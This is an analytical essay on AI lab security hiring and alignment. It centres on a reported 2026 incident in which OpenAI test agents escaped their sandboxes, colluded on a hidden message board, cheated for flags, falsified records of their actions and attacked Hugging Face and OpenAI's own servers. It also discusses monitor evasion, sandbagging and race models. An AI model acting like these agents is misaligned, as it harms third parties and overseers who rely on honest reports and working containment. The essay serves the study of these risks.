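In July 2026, a group of AI agents escaped from the sandboxes in which OpenAI was testing them, isolated computers that should have cut them off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to know what the models could do without them. It had told the agents to hack but, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, had not told them to leave the sandboxes.

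Two employees of METR, an independent evaluator, and one researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another through an unauthorised message board. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it.

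The agents were trying to pass a test, and many of them had tasks that could not be done. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already obtained their flags by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to reject a flag they had not earned. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its flag, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

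Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task, and some called it unethical. Most joined anyway because they judged the research would help the group, but a few refused. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR examined showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. In the cases METR saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI.

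The attack did limited damage. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and accessed some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without help. Agents then attacked OpenAI's own network and on 19 July gained administrator control of a cluster of research computers. An alert that day prompted an investigation, which led OpenAI to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said no customer data was affected.

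An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. Redwood Research attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. METR's findings are strong evidence of what the agents did, though the investigators had to rely heavily on AI tools to read some 1,300 very long transcripts, and OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication. The findings provide much less evidence about OpenAI's security, because the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the origin of the behaviour in training.

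### A security failure, an alignment failure or both

OpenAI's own account gives both an alignment explanation and a security one. The company found that agents cheated for reward, kept going when a task looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. Some of this behavior had become more common or more serious during training, where agents had earned rewards for it. On the security side, the sandbox had unknown flaws, and OpenAI had not applied its product protections to this test. It later calculated that the instructions and software surrounding its commercial models could have made such attacks more than 100 times less likely.

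The break-in was both a security failure and an alignment failure, because fixing either one would have prevented it. If the agents had stopped and reported that their tasks were impossible, the flaws in the sandbox would have done no harm that week. A sandbox that held would have kept Hugging Face safe, though the same agents would have gone on looking for a way to cheat.

Closing the security hole would not have held the agents for as long as changing what they were trying to do. OpenAI had already shut the agents out once. On 5 July, its staff found that agents had taken over the internal service that they later used for the message board. Over two days OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses, but it did not change what the agents were trying to do. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto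 the internet and rebuilt the board.

California instead blames OpenAI, which the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the further allegation that the company failed to cooperate with the state's investigation. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he considers unlawful.

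OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major lab had identified, and said, "We take misalignment seriously" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI and California both have a stake in how people describe the incident. OpenAI looks less at fault if the cause was mainly misalignment, an unsolved research problem that its rivals share, than if it was mainly poor containment, which would mean OpenAI neglected precautions it could have taken. In its complaint, California mocks talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction, yet it also accuses the models of deception and of ignoring instructions. California's case depends on both misalignment and poor containment, because using a weak sandbox is reckless mainly when the model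 inside it is dangerous.

### What a former intelligence officer could have contributed

The strongest evidence in favour of veterans is how OpenAI handled the warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test whose agents were probing the network, and the staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The administrator-level takeover came to light on 5 July, and testing was running again two days later. The leaders of the response had not understood the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to notice or act on several signs.

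Intelligence and counterintelligence officers train for this situation. When they find one compromised account, they ask who else is involved, what the intruder wanted and whether the intruder will be back. They would probably have been reluctant to restart the tests before they had answers. They also know that one office often holds information another needs, and would have looked for earlier reports like the one from May. Hugging Face's staff cut off the attack with ordinary network defence and without knowing what the agents had learned in training, which also supports the case for these officers.

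The veterans' habit of looking for a human opponent could also have misled them. These agents had no employer, took no money and feared no punishment, so neither vetting nor the threat of prosecution would have affected them. They were acting on a rule they imagined was in a scoring program. Someone who had studied how models learn to cheat for reward would have been more likely to guess that and to suggest removing the impossible tasks from the test.

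OpenAI thinks the best safeguard would have been its monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning for signs of cheating or sabotage. These also came from research on misbehaving models, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimated in its technical report that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The security team would still have had to respond to the alert and stop the run, which makes this the best example so far of security and alignment work depending on each other.

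OpenAI did have veterans at the time. Nakasone had been on the board's safety committee for two years, and Mahairas had run corporate security for almost a year. Their presence did not prevent the incident, and neither OpenAI nor METR credited a veteran with detecting or ending it. It would be unfair to conclude from this that they failed, because a director does not configure test computers and corporate security is a different job from research security. A committee that reviews models before release might never look closely at one that the company does not plan to release.

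### A well-guarded model with the wrong goals

The main objection to this argument is that guarding a model does not improve its alignment. Suppose a lab protects its weights to RAND's security level 5, no agent leaves its sandbox, and the lab asks the model to write the safety tests for its successor. If the model has learned to write tests that look thorough but are easy to pass, it will do harm through its assigned work without crossing any barrier. The lab could also release that model to millions of customers even if its security were perfect.

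Defenders of security reply that guarding the weights gives researchers time to examine a model, retrain it or decide never to release it. They can do none of this with a copy on someone else's servers. After the break-in, for example, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model responsible, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. OpenAI says this work came at significant cost and delayed its frontier research, so at least some of the resources came from building more capable models rather than from alignment.

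The reply is good, but it depends on how much time the barriers give researchers. In July, new barriers held for about a day, and better monitoring would have given a little more than a day's warning. That is enough time to stop a test, but far too little to find out why a model behaves as it does. METR's investigators needed six days on site just to establish what the agents had done, and OpenAI published an explanation more than five weeks after linking its agents to the attack. Barriers help alignment work only if they hold for weeks or months, or if the lab stops the model while its researchers work.

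More capable models may shorten that time further. In a lawsuit reported by Boone, California claims that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. California also claims that OpenAI published research a month later which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A barrier that stops this year's model may not stop next year's, so the delay is most useful to a lab that uses it for alignment work. For that work, alignment researchers need enough computing power to study the guarded model, permission to access its weights, and freedom to report bad news despite the new access rules.

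## Biological and cyber misuse: shared methods or competing priorities

Before releasing a model, a frontier lab tests whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether it lies, cheats or ignores limits. Both the misuse tests and the alignment tests need people skilled at finding out what a model can do, and few people have that skill. Misuse work is therefore where security priorities are most likely to draw staff away from alignment, and where alignment researchers can find the most methods to reuse.

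Misuse work suits people from security agencies because an analyst can ask who wants a weapon and what they still lack. Governments also have classified knowledge of weapons that companies cannot get on their own. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND ran with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, a virus made with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or pursue particular threat actors, and where the thresholds for deterrence and escalation lay. Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. RAND chose a misuse scenario, so the officials might have taken misalignment just as seriously, but misuse clearly fitted tools that their agencies already had.

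Misalignment may have no adversary, and there is no agreed test for it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how OpenAI let a limited number of people inside the company use a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests could anticipate every behaviour. A weapons expert, by contrast, can list most of the steps to a bomb in advance.

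### A classifier for questions about nuclear weapons

Anthropic's project with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after the US nuclear arsenal, is a good example of what security expertise can add. They built a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge secret, and Anthropic had to protect its customers' conversations, so neither could simply give its material to the other.

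The work began in April 2024. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous answers out of it. They then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, and Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier. To test it without real conversations, the teams took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more, over 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels against the right answers, Anthropic made corrections, and the two repeated the process.

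The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons questions, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2% of the time overall. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, since missing 5.2% of the harmful prompts produced an overall error rate of 3.8%. With 300 prompts, that would be about 219 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed 11, and 81 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms on 81 harmless prompts, the classifier's true false-alarm rate could be almost 4%.

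Even a much lower false-alarm rate matters, because few real conversations are dangerous. Suppose customers have 100,000 conversations about nuclear topics, 100 of them worrying, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 of the worrying ones and raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, there were false alarms because events in the Middle East had people discussing nuclear weapons. A second system, which summarised groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as discussion of the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

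The NNSA's main contribution was knowing which questions a weapons builder would ask. No agency has a comparable list of signs that a model has learned the wrong goal. A nuclear question also stays the same whether or not it is part of a test, while a misaligned model may behave well because it detects the test. Alignment researchers can copy the methods of the nuclear work, especially a first filter that uses little compute followed by a closer check, but they have to identify the signs of misalignment themselves.

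The project is weaker evidence for hiring veterans, because it started more than a year before Fontaine and the advisory council joined Anthropic, and the company credited the NNSA and the national laboratories. A lab can apparently get some of the most valuable security knowledge from a government partner without hiring a former official.

### What the safety frameworks require

Safety frameworks show which risks a lab has promised to act on. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria and noted that new laws increasingly use such frameworks to hold companies to account. The table compares four frameworks. Meta's entry comes from its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, which may no longer be the latest version.

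| Lab and version | Misuse thresholds | Misalignment or loss of control | What happens at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, with additions in August and September 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | No threshold of its own, but required safeguards once a model reaches critical cyber capability. AI self-improvement has a threshold | "High": safeguards before release. "Critical": safeguards during development too |
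| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, at two levels. None for cyberattacks | Yes, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Automated research has another threshold | Weapons: specified protections. Misalignment: a published account of the risk |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Yes, at a lower "tracked" level. AI research has critical levels | Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before release and, for misalignment, before high-risk internal use |
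| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | No | "High": no release. "Critical": development stops |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes weaker commitments on misalignment than on weapons. For weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections such as classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. For misalignment, it promises to publish what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them. The policy also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, which is that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. Its older policies were firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards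 in place in time.

Google DeepMind has moved in the other direction. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the misalignment levels were exploratory and came with no rule about how much risk the company would accept. By April 2026 it had added one. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model with enough stealth and awareness of its own situation needs either adequate safeguards or evidence that it is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. This rule covers high-risk uses inside Google as well as public release, whereas safeguards against misuse are required only before external release. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the update but criticised its reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

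OpenAI brought misalignment into its binding rules through its rules on cybersecurity risk. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a critical level, and Astra was the company's first model to reach that level in any category, doing so in cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that such a model needed safeguards against malicious users and against its own unauthorised actions. OpenAI's leaders make these decisions, overseen by a board committee that includes Nakasone, but the company has not said what part he played in this one.

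### Why misuse has firmer rules

If veterans had caused the uneven coverage, it should have appeared or grown after they arrived. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three came before Nakasone joined OpenAI's board and already covered weapons and hacking. Since then, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have strengthened their rules on misalignment. Anthropic has recruited from intelligence agencies and still has no cyber threshold, although these recruits would seem likely to want one.

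Differences in what labs can measure explain the pattern better. A hacking test has a clear result because the model either produces a working attack or doesn't, but there is no such score for whether a model has the right goals. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones.

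Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers several fields, including energy, robotics and weapons, but Anthropic says it tests only AI research for now, partly because that is easier to assess. Even for AI research, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that ruling out the threshold then in force required more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to avoid relying on those judgments alone. A lab can't easily promise to act at a threshold if it may not be able to tell when a model has reached it. But ease of measurement doesn't fully explain Anthropic's choices either, since hacking is probably the easiest risk to test and Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it.

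### How far misuse work has got

The biology thresholds are harder to apply than the cyber tests. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold, at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A well-funded team could use a model at that level in place of a specialist with skills that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with Anthropic's judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

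An experiment with people is the most direct check on such judgments. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect, but it could have missed a moderate one. If the groups were equal in size and 10% of the novices finished without AI, a trial of this size would miss a doubling to 20% more often than not. The models also dated from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about Opus 5.5.

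In cybersecurity, finding problems has become easier than fixing them. Anthropic's Glasswing project uses its models to find flaws in important software so that maintainers can repair them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reported a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix, although some repairs may be recent or missing from the ledger.

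More evaluators at Anthropic would not close that gap, because the maintainers have to make the repairs. Those repairs also help alignment, because a misaligned agent can exploit the same flaws a hacker would.

### What alignment work borrows

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI turned a misuse test into a test of misalignment. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents had been taking, and surrounded them with traps to see whether a model that could not solve its task would attack the surrounding security systems. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the traps in 56% of the tests when run without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the traps after an incident that showed it what to look for, and the next failure may look different. Other labs could use the same idea. eWeek's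 *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that models at Anthropic and Meta had also reached real organisations during evaluations.

Monitoring has followed a similar path. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added detectors that inspect the model's internal activity for signs that a customer is using it for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes using similar detectors on the company's own models during training and testing. They check every token, or small piece of text, that a model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive AI investigators. A serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The nuclear classifier also combined a broad first check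 with a closer second one.

Anthropic plans to treat its models much as a counterintelligence officer treats staff. It would keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by "insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". A veteran of insider-threat work would readily understand this plan, but the difficult part is still deciding what counts as suspicious behaviour in a model.

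Alignment researchers also borrow from fields outside national security. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured arguments for the safety of a training run, like those other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI admits it will be hard to make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Misuse testing also depends on alignment research. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. Suppose a future model did this unprompted in a biology test. It might answer 30 of 100 questions correctly when it could have answered 80, and the lab would release it with safeguards meant for a much weaker model. A security chief who cares only about bioweapons therefore has a good reason to fund research into whether models are honest.

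### Whether misuse work takes evaluators away

The case for competition rests on how labs divide up their evaluators. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026) objected in *OpenAI preparedness team* that no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

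OpenAI's list of subjects omits misalignment, but that alone doesn't show neglect, because the company has alignment researchers elsewhere. Separating the subjects could still cause trouble when a problem belongs to two of them. For example, an expert who runs hacking tests may record a stolen password as a success and never ask why the model looked for it.

OpenAI's use of computing power is better evidence, and it supports the opposite conclusion. After the break-in, the company had to move its research into more secure environments, and there was not room for everything at once. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work first. Many Astra workloads were still paused in August, and the company did not say how many belonged to alignment researchers.

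The new monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Most of that power goes to catching misaligned behaviour, so the monitoring would crowd out alignment work only if OpenAI took the computing power from alignment research.

The labs do not seem to have published how many evaluators work on each risk, and the evaluators have said little in public about whether biology and hacking tests keep them from studying misalignment. The nearest thing to an inside account comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the company had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If so, better testing of the model's hacking skills might have led OpenAI to switch on the monitors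 that look for misalignment.

Release deadlines are probably the greater danger to alignment work. When a launch is close, managers will assign evaluators first to the tests that can block it. OpenAI introduced an alignment test for Astra that could block even internal use, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* still listed alignment testing at that stage in November. This gives alignment tests a claim on evaluators' time similar to that of biology tests. Anthropic promises in its policy to report publicly on misalignment, but it promises specific protections against weapons, so its managers may feel more pressure to finish the weapons tests first.

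## Whether veterans bring a focus on China, and what that focus displaces

Much of the worry that security hires will crowd out alignment work is about China. The argument has four premises. The first is that security veterans see AI chiefly as a contest between the United States and China. The second is that people who see it that way make a capability advantage over China their goal. The third is that people with that goal see slowing down to fix an alignment problem as losing. The fourth is that the veterans' view reaches the people who decide what a lab does.

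The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument about a 24% chance of holding. A weaker version could still be right, for instance if veterans make a lab's leaders slightly more reluctant to delay a model.

### What the veterans say in public

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told the Aspen Security Forum in July 2025 that "we are in a competition with China for AI dominance", and he wholeheartedly supported the Trump administration in pursuing it. He said the United States had to build the most advanced models, get the rest of the world to use American AI, and get its own agencies to adopt it. He warned that the country could succeed at the first two and still face a strategic surprise if its agencies were slow to adopt AI. He wanted the United States to be "maxing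 out everything we can do" on chips, talent and energy.

Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI, on the same panel, said that when she joined the company about a year and a half earlier, she and the people she met talked about risk nearly all the time. Now they also discussed what would happen if the country missed the opportunities, which she thought was closer to the right balance. She said the biggest risk from AI was "keeping on doing things the same way that we've always been doing them".

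Neither of them mentioned misalignment. Only Charlie Dent, a former Republican congressman, used the word "aligns", and he meant that AI should fit American values and interests rather than China's. Mulligan came closest to the subject when an audience member asked who decides a model's values. She recommended reading OpenAI's model spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and added that Chinese developers were not open about theirs. A month later, Anthropic similarly described its advisory council as a way to help the United States and its allies keep their technological advantages. But the council's remit includes standards, which could in principle cover tests for misalignment.

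This is fair evidence that veterans put China first, but the setting explains some of that emphasis. The panel was about AI and national security, the audience was full of officials, and nobody asked about systems that disobey their makers. Mulligan was also more cautious than her remark about risk suggests. She wanted more testing before the armed forces relied on models in combat, and would have started with the military health system. She thought government should be able to look inside frontier development before a release.

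The veterans were asked the question a year later, in the summer of 2026, when Colin Kahl interviewed Chhabra and Sasha Baker for a Stanford podcast. Kahl had worked with both in government. According to the transcript in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, they first discussed China's progress, export controls and the business models of Chinese labs. Kahl then turned to the risks, including the Hugging Face break-in, which had happened only weeks earlier.

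Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, called the break-in an example of reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. She said the model knew the answers were on Hugging Face and was determined to finish its task. METR later found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Baker said the company responded by taking a hard look at its security settings and the "containers" that hold its models, which dealt only with the security half of the problem.

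Baker then raised a danger that Kahl had not listed. An AI agent that did not understand its limits could do something unexpected while carrying out a legitimate task, even if nobody intended harm. She thought the industry should pay this more attention and do "a little bit more research". She was describing misalignment without using the word, though the amount of research she asked for sounds small for the problem.

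Chhabra called the alignment challenges "really, really important". He said Anthropic had invested in alignment from its earliest days and tried to publish even minor cases of misbehaviour, because the consequences of misbehaviour could compound as agents took on more important tasks. Officials had been asking him how they could be sure agents would behave like the most professional intelligence or defence staff.

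Asked on a podcast to recommend something to read, he chose *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In one of its two endings, American leaders see signs that an AI system is misaligned but press on with it because China is close behind, and the system wipes out humanity. His recommendation suggests he has at least encountered the argument that racing China is dangerous.

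Critics would find stronger support in Baker's remark that national security risk is "really a lot of what we mean when we say safety". She said that cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons were a big part of safety, though not all of it. A company that understood safety this way could spend heavily on it and still neglect misalignment.

Veterans see AI as a national security matter. They bring up China and misuse unprompted, and discuss misalignment after an incident or when asked directly, so the premise that they see AI chiefly as a contest with China is about half right. Baker and Chhabra also spend their days talking to governments, which want to hear about China. What they say on a podcast may differ from what they say in a meeting about a model.

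### An argument the labs already had

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case for staying ahead of China while Chhabra was still in the White House. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by expanding quickly and limiting their adversaries' access to chips, then offer other countries the benefits of AI in return for their support. He took his name for this plan, the "entente strategy", from a forthcoming RAND document, so security analysts had influenced his thinking before the company appointed Fontaine or the council. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he argued for strict limits on chip sales to China after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a strong model.

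At OpenAI, the best-known version of the argument came from an alignment researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner. He had worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people, until OpenAI fired him in 2024. That June, the month Nakasone joined the board, Aschenbrenner published a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI as capable as leading researchers could plausibly arrive by 2027, that the labs were close to handing their secrets to China, and that the US government would end up running the project. He also thought alignment was unsolved and that a rushed transition could go badly wrong.

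Aschenbrenner saw staying ahead of China and making AI safe as parts of one plan. He argued that if China stole the key methods, the United States would lose its lead, and without a lead nobody could risk pausing to check whether the systems were safe. He was an alignment researcher with no career in security, so the China argument could arise within alignment work itself. That makes it harder to blame on the security veterans who came later.

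The veterans may still have made the argument more effective. A former White House official who says that China must not win sounds like someone who has read the intelligence, while a chief executive who says it sounds self-interested, because the same policy helps the company sell AI. At Anthropic, though, Amodei already believed that the contest with China mattered, so veterans would not have needed to persuade him.

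### What a lead would be for

A lead in AI capabilities can be a goal in itself or a way to gain time. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that denying chips to autocracies would slow them down for a few years, and that democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead. If he is right, a lab that cares about alignment should want a longer lead over China, and a veteran who protects that lead is helping alignment research.

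Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months, and Baker guessed about six. Chhabra thought it would be closer to 18 months if Chinese labs did not use distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Baker added that a distilled copy picks up an American model's abilities without its safeguards, and that this made Chinese models highly permissive. Chhabra argued that "you can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen", so export controls matter even when distillation works.

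He said those months were valuable because of cyber capabilities and national security, and did not mention using them for alignment. This is how his argument on the podcast differs from Amodei's in the essay, and it could matter a good deal, because a lab that uses a nine-month lead to build its next model nine months sooner gets no additional safety from it.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out some of the consequences in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each developer chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a developer down, but if it wins, its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A developer values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A developer with an e of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with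 an e of 1 considers losing as bad as disaster.

Suppose two developers know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own precautions to just under s − Δ. That level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so overtaking is worth just under s − Δ, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore tempting when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can take precautions up to Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to cut its own to overtake.

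The table shows how many months of precautions the leader would have time for if full precautions took a year. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Lead | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.75 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| 9 months | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| 18 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Security veterans could give a lab more time for precautions by preventing theft and distillation, which lengthens the lead. They could also reduce that time by treating a Chinese victory as a catastrophe, which can raise enmity on both sides. With a six-month lead, a rise in enmity from 0.5 to 1 removes six months of precautions, and extending the lead to nine months restores only three.

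However, the follower's temptation sets this limit, so American attitudes to China tighten it mainly if they make China's developers more hostile in return. That seems fairly likely, because the two governments watch each other closely. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the race becomes more dangerous as the developers learn more about one another's abilities. National security veterans may add to this danger, since their profession collects such information.

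The model is simplified, with one prize, no treaties, and a leader that uses its lead to take precautions. The nearest competitor may also be in the same country. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of China but only six weeks ahead of another American lab, which regards losing as at least as bad as a disaster. The leader then has only six weeks for precautions, and protecting the country from Chinese spies does not give it more time. An American lab that drops alignment work to keep up may therefore be worried about rivals in San Francisco, even if it tells Washington that the reason is China.

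### What officials did in RAND's exercises

RAND has tested how people make these choices in a series of two-hour exercises called Infinite Potential, which also includes the pandemic exercises described above. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the players are the president's senior security team. They receive a briefing on a crisis, discuss what to do, and then learn of a new development.

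RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In it, the players first heard that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI has no settled definition, but it usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A leading American company then announced that it had crossed a threshold for AGI and asked for government support.

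Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) reported in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that the players disagreed about what to do. Those who were less concerned about threats to humanity than about falling behind China wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of the advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

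Many players also looked for ways to remove obstacles for the American labs. They often proposed investment and looser energy rules, and discussed giving the labs access to sensitive or even classified data.

These results support the link between wanting an advantage over China and refusing to slow down, since the people who ranked China first chose acceleration. They give less support to the idea that a security background produces this ranking, because players who heard the same briefing and played the same kind of role disagreed. The scenario also opened with a Chinese crash programme, which would make almost anyone think about China.

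The Robot Insurgency scenario was a better test of how such people react to misalignment. The players first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents beyond anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through the world's networks and had begun to take over factories.

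*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that what the players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
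| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The players saw that these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise forces against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Chinese engineers to help shut down a rogue agent. The players wanted much faster ways to identify who or what was behind an attack, and a back channel to China set up in advance.

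Those who asked for that back channel did not regard AI only as a contest with China. Players in all four runs said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. In the fourth run, all 11 players were officials, so there were no analysts among them to persuade them. Across the four runs, 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere.

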